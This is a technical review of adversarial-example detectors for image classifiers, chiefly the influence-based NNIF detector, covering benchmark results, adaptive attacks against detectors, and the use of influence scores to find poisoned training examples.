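Adding the earlier layers raises NNIF's AUC on CIFAR-100 under PGD from 83.1% to 96.6%, whereas the Mahalanobis detector gains only six points. This fits the earlier suggestion that an attacked image still resembles its original class in the first layers. NNIF measures the distance to the same helpful examples at every layer, so it can detect a change in which class the image resembles. The Mahalanobis detector finds the closest class at each layer separately, without checking whether it is the same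 one throughout.

Using more layers can also lower NNIF's score. On CIFAR-100 under DeepFool, it scores 84.2% with only the penultimate layer and 77.2% with all layers. Overfitting is a likely reason, because each layer adds 160 numbers per image in this test and there are at most 1,416 normal and attacked images to train on.

### Results when the attack is new

A defender usually can't train a detector on the attack it will face. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained detectors on FGSM alone and tested them on the other five attacks. The AUCs for CIFAR-10 were:

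| Detector | Layers | JSMA | DeepFool | CW | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | Penultimate | 94.9 | 95.2 | 96.8 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| LID | Penultimate | 94.7 | 95.4 | 97.7 | 90.3 | 82.5 |
| LID | All | 91.7 | 84.5 | 91.7 | 85.6 | 70.9 |
| Mahalanobis | Penultimate | 99.0 | 95.0 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 68.9 |
| Mahalanobis | All | 96.1 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 84.2 | 68.3 |
| NNIF | Penultimate | 94.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 93.9 | 87.0 |
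| NNIF | All | 92.8 | 79.8 | 84.4 | 81.7 | 70.0 |

With all layers, NNIF's AUC on DeepFool falls from 99.3% to 79.8% when FGSM is the only attack in its training data. DkNN's AUC falls by less than a point, to 95.2%. NNIF does much better with the penultimate layer alone. Its AUC on DeepFool is then 98.0%, and it has the best AUC for every new attack except JSMA. The same holds on the other two datasets.

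The likely explanation is that FGSM disturbs every pixel and so leaves strong traces in the early layers. A detector that can use those layers learns to rely on the traces, then misses attacks such as DeepFool that make much smaller changes. LID and the Mahalanobis detector show the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to influence scores.

The defender therefore has to choose between using all layers, which gives NNIF its near-perfect score on FGSM but transfers poorly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and using the penultimate layer, which transfers well but gives only 87.8% on FGSM. Training on several attacks at once might reduce this conflict, but these tests used only one. The results on CIFAR-100 are more mixed. NNIF with all layers has a higher AUC than the other detectors on four of the five new attacks, but it scores only about 64% on DeepFool and EAD.

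### Is influence responsible for the gain?

Cohen and colleagues also tested which of the four groups of numbers matter, using the penultimate layer on CIFAR-10:

| Numbers given to the detector | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances to helpful examples | 84.2 | 97.4 | 99.8 | 97.3 |
| Ranks of helpful examples | 64.9 | 85.3 | 98.3 | 81.9 |
| Distances to harmful examples | 79.0 | 83.2 | 82.1 | 90.0 |
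| Ranks of harmful examples | 51.4 | 51.9 | 66.1 | 53.1 |
| All four groups | 87.8 | 97.7 | 99.8 | 99.1 |

The distances to the helpful examples account for almost all of the detection performance. On DeepFool, they reach 99.8% alone, and adding the other groups doesn't change this figure. The simpler detector, which applies a threshold to these distances, is based on this result.

The argument for NNIF was that an attack breaks the match between helpful examples and nearest neighbours, and the ranks measure this match more directly than the distances do. On DeepFool, the ranks alone reach 98.3%, which supports the argument. But on FGSM they reach only 64.9%, compared with 84.2% for the distances, and on CW they reach 81.9%, compared with 97.3%. For these two attacks, much of the signal must come from how far the input lies from the helpful examples, regardless of how many other training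 images are closer.

The results for the harmful examples suggest the same thing. Almost all of these examples come from other classes, and their ranks barely help to detect three of the four attacks. Yet the distances to them separate normal from attacked images with an AUC of 79% to 90%. An attack moves an image towards other classes, so the distance to almost any set of images from those classes might change in a similar way.

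The ablation has no control for this possibility. It removes groups of numbers, but never replaces the helpful examples with training images chosen without influence scores. Three replacements would be informative:

- The M nearest neighbours that have the predicted label. If these work as well, a defender needs only a nearest-neighbour search.
- M random training images with the predicted label. These would show how much of the signal is simply the distance to the predicted class.
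- The M training images with the predicted label and the highest loss. Since high-loss images dominate the helpful lists, this set may overlap with them considerably, though it would be the same for every input with that label.

None of the three rival detectors can replace these controls. DkNN uses the labels of neighbours but ignores distances, LID uses only ratios of distances, and the Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the closest class, whatever the network predicts. Only NNIF measures the distance to particular images that support the prediction. That could explain its advantage even if choosing the images with influence scores took more computation than necessary.

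The detectors also differ in how many inputs they give the logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 under DeepFool, NNIF supplies 400 numbers per layer, while LID and the Mahalanobis detector supply one each. Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, found that LID detects attacks reliably only if the detector keeps a separate value for each neighbour and uses a non-linear classifier. The LID detector in the 2020 comparison averaged the neighbours into one score, which discarded information that NNIF kept. Craighero (2023) instead combined LID, Mahalanobis and one-class support vector machine scores, reasoning that each captures a different property of the input. Either approach would be a harder test for NNIF than a single score per layer.

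### Honest mistakes and unusual inputs

The AUCs also leave out the normal images that the network misclassified, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. If NNIF could not tell these images from attacked ones at all, its AUC on them would be 50%. The overall AUC is an average over normal inputs, so including the misclassified images, which make up about 8% of the CIFAR-10 test set, would lower the AUC under DeepFool from 99.3% to 95.4%. On CIFAR-100, where they make up 32%, the AUC under CW would fall from 96.5% to 81.6%.

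This assumption is pessimistic, and the other detectors would probably lose accuracy too, so the ranking might stay the same. An alarm also has some value when the model misclassifies an input that nobody attacked, since the prediction is still wrong. But a defender who treats every alarm as an attack would misjudge how often attacks happen.

Inputs unlike anything in the training set could also cause false alarms, and the comparison did not include any. Lee and colleagues designed the Mahalanobis detector to flag both such inputs and attacks, but researchers have often studied the two problems separately. Lorenz (2024) writes in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* that most studies of detectors for unusual inputs neglect adversarial examples.

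### Why later studies rank the same detectors differently

Two later studies reran some of the rival detectors on CIFAR-10 and obtained very different results. Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph*, attacked a deeper network, ResNet-110, and chose the smallest change that still fooled it on more than half of the images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, used ResNet-34 and the same division of the data as the 2020 study, but generated the attacks with different software and settings. The AUCs compare as follows:

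| Attack | Detector | Cohen and colleagues | Abusnaina and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | DkNN | 96.9 | 61.5 | 86.1 |
| CW | LID | 97.8 | 55.6 | 99.9 |
| CW | Mahalanobis | 96.5 | not tested | 99.8 |
| PGD | DkNN | 86.8 | 51.2 | 84.9 |
| PGD | LID | 93.2 | 68.0 | 72.9 |
| PGD | Mahalanobis | 94.7 | not tested | 88.5 |

The same detector can be close to perfect in one study and close to chance in another, and studies can run the same named attack with different settings. Abusnaina and colleagues limited how much CW could change any pixel, whereas the 2020 version minimised the straight-line distance. Wang and colleagues required their CW attack to reach the wrong label by a margin, which may push the image further from its original class and make it easier to detect.

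The smaller changes to the images are a more likely cause of DkNN's low scores in 2021 than its use of several layers, although using several layers had also worked badly in 2020. Abusnaina and colleagues tested a related detector that used only the last embedding, and it too scored low, with just 65.3% on CW and 54.5% on PGD.

Wang and colleagues include NNIF in their comparison but did not replicate it. Their legible NNIF figures for ResNet-34 match those in the 2020 study to two decimal places. The NNIF entries are blank for AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks that the 2020 study did not use, and for new settings of FGSM, JSMA and PGD. They say they kept the original NNIF settings because retraining takes so long.

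NNIF's copied scores are hard to compare with the other detectors' new scores, because only the other detectors were run on the new attacks. On CIFAR-100 under CW, NNIF's copied score is 96.5%, and the new scores are 99.3% for LID, 98.0% for the Mahalanobis detector and 74.6% for DkNN. In 2020 those three scored 67.8%, 74.4% and 93.8%. Their order has reversed and NNIF has dropped from first place to third, but its score might also have risen or fallen if it had been run on the new attacks.

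DeepFool gives more consistent results, perhaps because it always stops near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues obtained 75.9% for DkNN, 66.0% for the Mahalanobis detector and 61.1% for LID. The three ranked in the same order as in 2020. DkNN's score was within one point of its 2020 score and the Mahalanobis detector's was within four, but LID's was more than nine points higher.

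Tonni and Dras independently ran NNIF on text and also adapted the Mahalanobis detector. They reported state-of-the-art results, which suggests that the approach doesn't depend on one research group's code. Because they worked on text, their results don't show how the detectors rank on images.

### Newer detectors that do without influence

Abusnaina et al. and Wang et al. each proposed a detector that applies a small neural network to activations. Like NNIF, both detectors need attacked images for training, but neither computes influence.

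A latent neighbourhood graph describes the relations among an input's neighbours as well as their positions. Abusnaina and colleagues' detector has a reference set of normal images and attacked copies of them. It finds the input's five nearest neighbours in this set, then the five nearest neighbours of each of those, and links the input to these images. It also links pairs of neighbours according to a learned function of the distance between them. A graph neural network, which combines information along the links, then classifies the input as normal or attacked.

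On CIFAR-10 this detector scored 99.9% on FGSM, 91.4% on PGD and 89.7% on CW, far above DkNN and LID in the same tests. Most of the gain remained without any links, when the AUC on PGD was still 87.2%. The attacked reference images mattered more in a simpler version that linked only nearest neighbours, and removing them cut its AUC on PGD from 85.8% to 54.3%. The full detector again transferred poorly to other attacks on CIFAR-10. When trained on CW, it scored 63.1% on PGD and 58.5% on AutoAttack. Abusnaina and colleagues criticised NNIF for computing influence over the entire training set for each input, but did not include it in their tests.

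Wang and colleagues treat the activations at five successive points in the classifier as the words of a sentence, and classify it with a small network of the kind used to judge whether a text is positive or negative. They reason that an attack's effect grows from layer to layer, so the sequence contains information that a single layer lacks. On CIFAR-100, the detector scored 94.5% on DeepFool and 94.4% on EAD, the two attacks on which every detector had scored below 80% in 2020. It takes less than five milliseconds per image.

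These results weaken the case that detection needs influence, since a small trained network can detect attacks well from activations alone. They do not show that this network would beat NNIF on the same attacks. Like NNIF, the newer detector also has difficulty with attacks it was not trained on. After training on FGSM alone, it scored 64.9% on DeepFool for CIFAR-100, close to the 64.3% for NNIF using all layers.

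*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this difficulty with BEYOND, a detector that needs no attacked images for training. Its "neighbours" are 50 altered copies of the input, not training examples. BEYOND makes the copies by flipping, cropping, recolouring or removing the colour. A second network, trained without labels to give similar embeddings to different versions of the same image, processes them. BEYOND counts how many copies receive the label that the original classifier gave the input, and how many have an embedding similar to the input's. If either count is too low, it flags the input.

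He and colleagues justify this with an approximation. Suppose an attack shifts the input's embedding by a vector ε, but shifts an altered copy's embedding by a smaller vector m, because cropping or recolouring disrupts the attack. The two embeddings would be almost equal without the attack, so the distance between them is about ‖ε − m‖, which is at least ‖ε‖ − ‖m‖. The more an alteration weakens the attack, the further apart the embeddings must be. This holds only if the attack also shifts the second network's embedding, even though it was designed for the original classifier. The label check depends less on this, since it can also succeed if the attack doesn't affect the second network.

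In their tests on CIFAR-10, BEYOND scored about 99% on all five attacks, including AutoAttack, while DkNN scored between 51% and 62%. On ImageNet, BEYOND scored 97.6% on FGSM, 96.3% on PGD and 95.5% on CW. They did not compare it with NNIF. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier version of BEYOND, which scored 95.1% on CW and 95.6% on AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it scored 85.1% on EAD, ten points above NNIF's 2020 result, though again on a different version of the attack.

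Even if BEYOND detects more than NNIF, embeddings may still lack information that influence scores contain. BEYOND's advantage could come from its separately trained network, which neither NNIF nor the detectors it was originally compared with have. That network must also be accurate, or its labels will disagree with the classifier's on normal images. The one that He and colleagues used for CIFAR-100 labelled 66% of normal images correctly, compared with 75% for the protected classifier.

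In the preprint of the same work, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) set BEYOND to flag 5% of normal images. At that setting, it caught 83% of PGD attacks and 93% of AutoAttack attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 61% of FGSM attacks on ImageNet. If one input in a thousand were a PGD attack on CIFAR-10, at these rates it would raise about 60 false alarms for every attack it caught.

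## Does detection survive an attacker who knows the detector?

The attacks described so far were not designed to evade the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. Cohen and colleagues tested NNIF against one such attack and concluded that NNIF is robust. Their results only weakly support this conclusion, because the attack often failed to fool even the classifier and probably targeted the wrong training examples. As of December 2026, no other research group appears to have published an adaptive attack on NNIF.

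### The test by NNIF's own developers

The attacker in this test knows the classifier's parameters, the training data and the detection method, but not the weights of the detector's logistic regression. The attack, CW-Opt, adds to CW a penalty on the embedding-space distance between the attacked image and the training examples most helpful for the original image. It therefore favours images that the network misclassifies but that stay close to the examples supporting the correct answer.

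The penalty covered 50 helpful examples for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and five for CIFAR-100. The detector used only the penultimate layer, and only the ranks and distances of helpful examples. Cohen and colleagues reported its accuracy, the share of normal and attacked images that it judges correctly, instead of the AUC. All figures are in per cent:

| Dataset | Attack | Attack success on the classifier | NNIF accuracy | NNIF accuracy, distances only |
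|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 94.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| | CW-Opt | 86.3 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CW | 98.9 | 85.4 | 74.1 |
| | CW-Opt | 99.1 | 91.2 | 65.5 |
| SVHN | CW | 95.7 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| | CW-Opt | 46.0 | 75.2 | 75.3 |

Accuracy falls by about one point on CIFAR-10 and by more than 19 points on SVHN. On CIFAR-100 it rises by almost six points, which is unexpected because the attack is designed to evade the detector.

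Cohen and colleagues suggest that the drop on SVHN is a selection effect. CW-Opt changed the label of only 46% of the test images, and these may be the images whose attacked versions are hardest to detect. DkNN, LID and the Mahalanobis detector also lost between 16 and 25 points on SVHN, which fits this explanation. Running plain CW on the same 46% of images would show whether accuracy falls as far, but the paper doesn't report this check.

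Even if the explanation is correct, an attacker might still gain. An attacker cares about the share of attempts that fool both the classifier and the detector. Suppose that the detector errs equally often on normal and attacked images, and that the attacked images used to measure its accuracy had all fooled the classifier. Plain CW would then fool both on about 5% of SVHN images, and CW-Opt on about 11%. On CIFAR-10, the share would be close to 8% for both attacks.

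The real shares of missed attacks and false alarms could be quite different, because accuracy combines the two. With equal numbers of normal and attacked images, 75% accuracy could mean that the detector missed half of the attacks and raised no false alarms, or that it caught every attack but flagged half of the normal images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend reporting, at a minimum, the share of attacks caught when the detector flags 1% of normal inputs.

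The detector, NNIF, may also have had an advantage it would lack in practice, because it had probably trained on CW-Opt before the test. The paper lists CW-Opt's success rate on the validation images, which train the detector, as well as on the test images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified. A deployed detector would therefore have trained on older attacks, and NNIF's accuracy against CW-Opt in that situation is unknown.

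### The penalty concerns the wrong examples

If an attack makes the classifier label a photograph of a cat as "dog", the helpful examples that NNIF checks are mostly dogs. The penalty in CW-Opt instead keeps the image close to the examples that were helpful for the original photograph, which are cats. This may leave the image further from the dogs that support its new label, which is the mismatch that NNIF detects.

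The results on CIFAR-100 fit this account. Adding the ranks to the distances raises NNIF's accuracy by 11 points under plain CW (from 74.1% to 85.4%) and by 26 points under CW-Opt (from 65.5% to 91.2%). If the image stays among the cats, many cats will be closer to it than the helpful dogs are, so the dogs' ranks become more unusual even if their distances do not. Cohen and colleagues give a compatible reason for the rise in accuracy, which is that the attack uses only distances while the detector also uses ranks.

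The Mahalanobis detector's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 64.2% to 52.0%, close to chance. Because the detector ignores the network's prediction, it should classify an image that stays close to its original class as normal. CW-Opt may therefore be better at evading the Mahalanobis detector than at evading NNIF. But the pattern doesn't hold on CIFAR-10, where the Mahalanobis detector's accuracy rose slightly.

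Cohen and colleagues modelled CW-Opt on an attack that Carlini and Wagner had used against a kernel-density detector. That detector estimates how densely the training examples of the predicted class surround an input in the embedding space, and flags inputs in sparse regions. The two attacks differ in three ways that matter:

- Carlini and Wagner's penalty draws the image towards training examples of the class that the network now predicts. The penalty in CW-Opt draws it towards the class it is supposed to leave.
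- Their penalty drops to zero once the image lies in a denser region than half of the training examples do. The one in CW-Opt never stops pulling, so it continues to work against the misclassification even when the image would already pass the detector.
- They first found an image that fooled the classifier and then adjusted it to pass the detector, which let them weight the two aims differently. CW-Opt pursues both with a single weight.

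The constant pull and the single weight could explain why CW-Opt failed on more than half of the SVHN images. CW-Opt has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, and an attacker without a limit can always succeed, if necessary by replacing the image with a different one. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat a success rate below 100% for an unlimited attack as a sign that the attack is working badly. EAD, another attack in the study with no fixed limit, also fell below 100%, fooling the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on only 48% of test images.

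Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is a substitute. They write that the attack should in theory have considered the attacked image's own neighbours, but that differentiating through a nearest-neighbour search is not feasible.

### Are ranks a real obstacle?

An attack like CW uses gradients to decide how to change each pixel. Neighbour ranks are whole numbers, so a small change to an image usually leaves them all the same, and occasionally makes one jump. The gradient of a rank is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attack can't use it to choose pixel changes. Cohen and colleagues argue that this makes NNIF harder to attack. The choice of the M most helpful examples is also discontinuous, because an example is either in the list or not.

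The paper's results give little support outside CIFAR-100 to the argument that ranks protect NNIF. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, NNIF has almost the same accuracy with and without ranks, so the ranks can't have protected it there.

Athalye and colleagues showed how to attack a defence when part of it has no useful gradient. They run the defence unchanged to get its output, but calculate the gradient as if that part were a similar, smooth function. The gradient is slightly wrong, but usually good enough over many steps. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. Attacks that only observe a model's outputs don't need gradients.

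Two studies show that a nearest-neighbour search can be attacked using gradients. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) describes a gradient-based attack on DkNN, tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It performed significantly better than earlier attacks, including the adaptive attack that DkNN's developers had tried. *AdvKnn* (2019) describes a differentiable approximation of the nearest-neighbour calculation, which supplies the gradients that the original lacks. Neither study shows that NNIF would fail, since NNIF combines ranks with influence scores.

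Computation may be the larger obstacle. An attack on one image that recalculated the NNIF score 1,000 times would use as many training gradients as training the CIFAR-10 classifier five times. This may have deterred researchers from testing NNIF, but Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because attacking it takes longer. An attacker may also need less computation than the defender. Carlini and Wagner evaded the kernel-density detector using a random sample of 100 training images, less than 5% of those the detector relied on. The faster influence methods that would make NNIF practical to deploy would also make it easier to attack.

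### How similar detectors have fared

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Five added no robustness against an attacker who knew the detector, three added a little, and two were effective only on simple datasets. The kernel-density detector is the closest to NNIF's family, and Carlini and Wagner describe it as effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier on network features. On MNIST, it forced the attacker to make larger changes to the images. The average distance from the original rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it, because 80% of the attacked images lay in denser regions than the originals.

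A failed attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. Carlini and Wagner tested another detector, which switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the predictions vary. Their first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. They traced the failure to the quantity the attack was optimising, chose a different one, and evaded the detector 98% of the time.

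LID has a similar history. Its developers tried an adaptive attack, which failed, and argued that LID is hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues then found that LID misses adversarial examples that the network assigns to the wrong class with high confidence, so an attacker can evade the detector without knowing it exists. They list the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 5%.

It would be easy to test NNIF on high-confidence examples, but the 2020 study hardly does so for CW. In the released code, CW only has to raise the wrong class's score 0.8 above the next class's, which makes the wrong class about 2.2 times as probable as the next. Most of these images probably lie near a class boundary, where NNIF should work best. PGD has no such stopping point and probably produces more confident errors. NNIF scored 94.0% against PGD on CIFAR-10 using only the penultimate layer, which is some evidence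 in NNIF's favour, though the detector had trained on the same attack.

By 2020 most new defences came with an adaptive test, but the tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they studied. These defences had been accepted at leading conferences, and almost all of the original papers included adaptive attacks. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied, and all twelve confirmed the findings.

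Two of the faults that Tramèr and colleagues describe resemble those of CW-Opt. Researchers often reuse an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it properly to the new one. They also often optimise a poor proxy for success, so the attack may fail even if the search finds the best possible value. A penalty on distance from the original image's helpful examples seems to be such a proxy.

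Tramèr and colleagues used feature matching against several of the detectors among the thirteen. The attacker chooses a normal image from another class and alters the input until the network represents the two images in much the same way. One detector compares the network's class scores before and after adding random noise to the input. Matching the scores of a normal image reduced the accuracy of the defended CIFAR-10 classifier to 17%, and averaging over the noise reduced it to zero.

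Feature matching can push an attacked image deep into the dogs' region, which might remove the mismatch in the last layer, but nobody has published a test of it against NNIF. The version that uses all layers might resist better, but Cohen and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

*Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* presents a more general attack that reduced five published detectors to near-chance performance without being customised for any of them. Three of the five had passed their developers' own adaptive tests. The detectors performed acceptably only when trained on more than 1,000 examples of the attack. A more recent master's thesis, *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), still describes most detectors as either collapsing under white-box attacks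 or failing to generalise to other attacks.

Many detectors that passed their developers' own adaptive tests later failed stronger ones, so passing such a test is weak evidence of robustness. This record doesn't prove that NNIF is easy to evade, and researchers may choose to study defences that look breakable.

### Testing the attack before trusting the result

When an attack fails, either the defence is robust or the attack is too weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a way to tell the difference. They modify the defended classifier so that an adversarial example is certain to exist for each test image, then check whether the attack finds it:

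1. Choose the largest change that the attacker may make, and create two sets of altered copies of a test image. The copies in one set differ from the image by much less than this limit, and those in the other set differ by exactly the limit.
2. Keep the network up to the penultimate layer, and replace the last layer with one that separates the two sets perfectly.
3. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from the unaltered image. Any copy at the limit is a valid adversarial example, so a competent attack should find one.
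4. Compare the attack with random guessing, using about as many attempts. If guessing does equally well, the test was too easy.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. For detectors, the test has two versions. In the first, the detector must accept the planted examples, so the attack has to find an image that the new classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. But the detector might rarely flag images in this artificial task, and then an attack that ignores the detector would pass. The second version therefore requires the attack to find an image that the detector flags instead.

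The original attacks failed this test for eleven of thirteen published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. One of those two was a detector by Yang and colleagues that analyses activations in the classifier's earlier layers. The original attack ignored the detector and succeeded on 26% of images in the first version of the test and 63% in the reversed one. A feature-matching attack succeeded on 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

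Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for an evaluation to be valid. Two flawed evaluations passed, one of them because it used a sound attack with the wrong labels, an error the test can't detect.

Applying the test to NNIF would take some work, because influence scores depend on the last layer and on the labels of the training images. The new last layer distinguishes small changes from large ones, and the training images have no labels for that task. Researchers would have to decide how to calculate influence in the modified network. They would also have to limit the size of the changes, because CW-Opt does not. Zimmermann and colleagues say that defences with unusual designs may need their own version of the test.

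### What a robust detector would imply

The difference in difficulty between detection and classification is smaller than it seems, even though detection doesn't require finding the correct label. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be used to build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

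Suppose the network labels a normal image x₀ correctly, and the detector accepts x₀ but flags every misclassified image within distance ε of it. An attacker changes x₀ into x, moving it by at most ε/2. We can classify x by searching all images within ε/2 of x for one that the detector accepts, then returning the network's label for that image. Such an image always exists, because x₀ itself is within range. The image found is at most ε/2 from x, and therefore at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x₀. The detector would have flagged any misclassified image that close to x₀, so the label must be correct.

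This classifier would take far too much computation to run. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can change by up to two steps in either direction, the classifier has to search 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, images. But the construction needs no additional training data, and researchers can use it to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

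Tramèr (2022) adds in the conference version that the argument also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε, again with an impractical amount of computation. Robust detection and robust classification are therefore nearly equivalent if computation is ignored. A practical detector could still be easier to build than a practical classifier, since the proof doesn't rule out that it needs less computation.

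NNIF scored almost 100% against FGSM on CIFAR-10 with all layers. In the released code, this attack can change each pixel value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If NNIF detected every attack of that size equally well, there would exist a classifier that labelled about 92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after any change of up to 0.05 per pixel. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier that Athalye and colleagues examined, which had been trained on adversarial examples, kept only 47% accuracy at 0.031. Later versions of such training do better, but a jump to 92% at a larger limit would be extraordinary, so NNIF's near-perfect score is much more likely to be specific to FGSM.

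Cohen and colleagues don't say how large a change to an image NNIF can withstand from an attacker who knows about it, and they don't report how much CW-Opt altered the images. Without a stated limit on the size of the change, Tramèr's argument can't be applied to their claim of robustness. A convincing test would set that limit and report how many attacks within it fool both the classifier and the detector, with the detector's false-alarm rate held fixed.

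## Can influence scores find poisoned training examples?

A defender can use influence scores to search the training data for poison in two ways. In scanning, the defender knows of no attack and ranks all the training examples by how suspicious they are. In tracing, the defender starts from a victim, a test input that the poisons caused the model to misclassify, and looks for the examples responsible. Scanning works well for isolated wrong labels but often misses groups of poisons. Tracing can find such groups, though usually only if the defender corrects the scores first.

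### Scanning by self-influence

Scanning has no test input, so it ranks the training examples by their self-influence. Koh and Liang proposed this ranking in 2017 and tested it on 4,147 emails labelled as spam or normal. They flipped the labels of a random 10%, trained a logistic regression on the words in the emails, and simulated a person who checks emails and corrects any flipped labels. They repeated this 40 times with different labels flipped. Checking the emails with the largest self-influence first repaired the data with fewer checks than checking those with the highest loss first or checking in random order.

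In the last-layer formula without the inverse Hessian, an example's self-influence is minus the squared size of its error times the squared size of its embedding, so the ranking picks out examples with large errors and large embeddings. A spam email labelled as normal has a large error because similar emails with correct labels train the model to predict spam. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reports a similar test on mislabelled images and recommends self-influence for choosing which labels people should check.

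Simpler scores may work as well as influence scores. If the inverse Hessian is left out for the whole network, an example's self-influence is minus the squared length of its gradient, so a defender can rank examples by gradient length directly. *Traceprop* reports tests in which gradient-based attribution did no better than gradient length or similarity of representations at finding wrong labels or planted backdoors.

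Another option is to measure influence on ordinary inputs. For text summarisers, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) averages each training example's influence over 1,000 clean documents, but only as a first filter before other checks.

### Why groups of poisons stay hidden

Poisons that share a trigger support one another, unlike randomly flipped labels. Suppose a trigger appears in k poisoned examples and nowhere else, and the model has a single weight w for it. Each poison demands an output of 1, and a penalty of ½w² discourages large weights. Training then minimises

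½k(1 − w)² + ½w²

which gives w = k/(k + 1). With one poison, w is 0.5, and removing the poison reduces it to zero. With 20 poisons, w is 0.952, and removing one of them still leaves 0.950. The 20 leave-one-out effects add up to 0.048, a twentieth of the effect of removing the whole group.

Self-influence shrinks even faster. Each poison has an error of 1/(k + 1), and the second derivative of the total loss is k + 1, so the influence formula predicts that removing one poison raises its own loss by 1/(k + 1)³. This increase is 0.125 for a single poison and about 0.0001 for one of 20. The other poisons reduce its error and also limit how far the weight moves when it is removed, an effect that Koh and Liang call "resistance".

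In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022), Lin, Zhang and colleagues planted 50 CIFAR-10 images with a red square as the backdoor trigger and trained models on random subsets of the data. Randomly discarding up to half of the training set did not weaken the attack.

One version of the experiment had only 20 poisons and used influence functions to trace them. Every training example was scored by its influence on the average loss over 20 test inputs, which gave the method more information than a scan would have. Only 2 of the 20 poisons were among the 190 examples with the highest scores. A random choice of 190 examples would usually include none, so the scores contained some information, but removing all 190 would have left 18 poisons in place.

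More accurate influence estimates would not have solved the problem. Lin and colleagues also measured the true leave-one-out effects, which influence functions approximate, by retraining without each poison and without each of the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring examples. Many of the poisons had effects almost as small as those of clean examples.

Their own method measures how much adding an example changes the prediction, averaged over random subsets of many sizes. Adding a poison changes the prediction more when the subset contains few others. In the model with one weight, the first poison raises w by 0.5 and the twentieth by only 0.002. On the attack with 20 poisons, the method found 59% of them, and 95% of the examples it flagged were poisons. But it had to train roughly 2,500 models, by their formula for the number of subsets.

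### Normalising the gradients

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, traced the problem to the low loss of the poisons and found a correction that needs much less computation. They demonstrated the problem with networks that classify images as frogs or airplanes. To 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs they added 150 handwritten zeros, all labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros misclassified handwritten digits about half of the time, roughly as often as guessing would. Networks trained with them classified every new zero as an airplane, so the added zeros must have caused this result. Yet influence functions ranked photographs of frogs as the most influential examples.

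The networks found the zeros so easy that their losses were usually several orders of magnitude lower than those of the photographs. Low losses mean short gradients and therefore low influence scores, so Hammoudeh and Lowd divide each gradient by its length. Their main score, GAS (gradient aggregated similarity), compares a training example z with a test input t at several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training:

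GAS(z, t) = Σ over checkpoints of (η/b) · (g_z · g_t) / (‖g_z‖ ‖g_t‖)

Here g_z and g_t are the two gradients, η is the learning rate and b is the number of examples in a training batch. The last fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so their lengths no longer affect the score. GAS doesn't use an inverse Hessian, and helpful examples have positive scores. Using checkpoints also helps because the network may still be learning from the poisons at the early checkpoints, but by the end of training it fits them almost perfectly.

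In the earlier example, training cat B was 38 times as helpful as cat A because the network fitted B badly. If all the embeddings have length one, normalising the last-layer gradients changes the scores to 0.70 for B and 0.95 for A, which almost exactly match how similar each cat's embedding is to the test photograph's embedding. In the last layer, normalised influence is therefore close to a nearest-neighbour measure restricted to examples whose errors point in the same direction.

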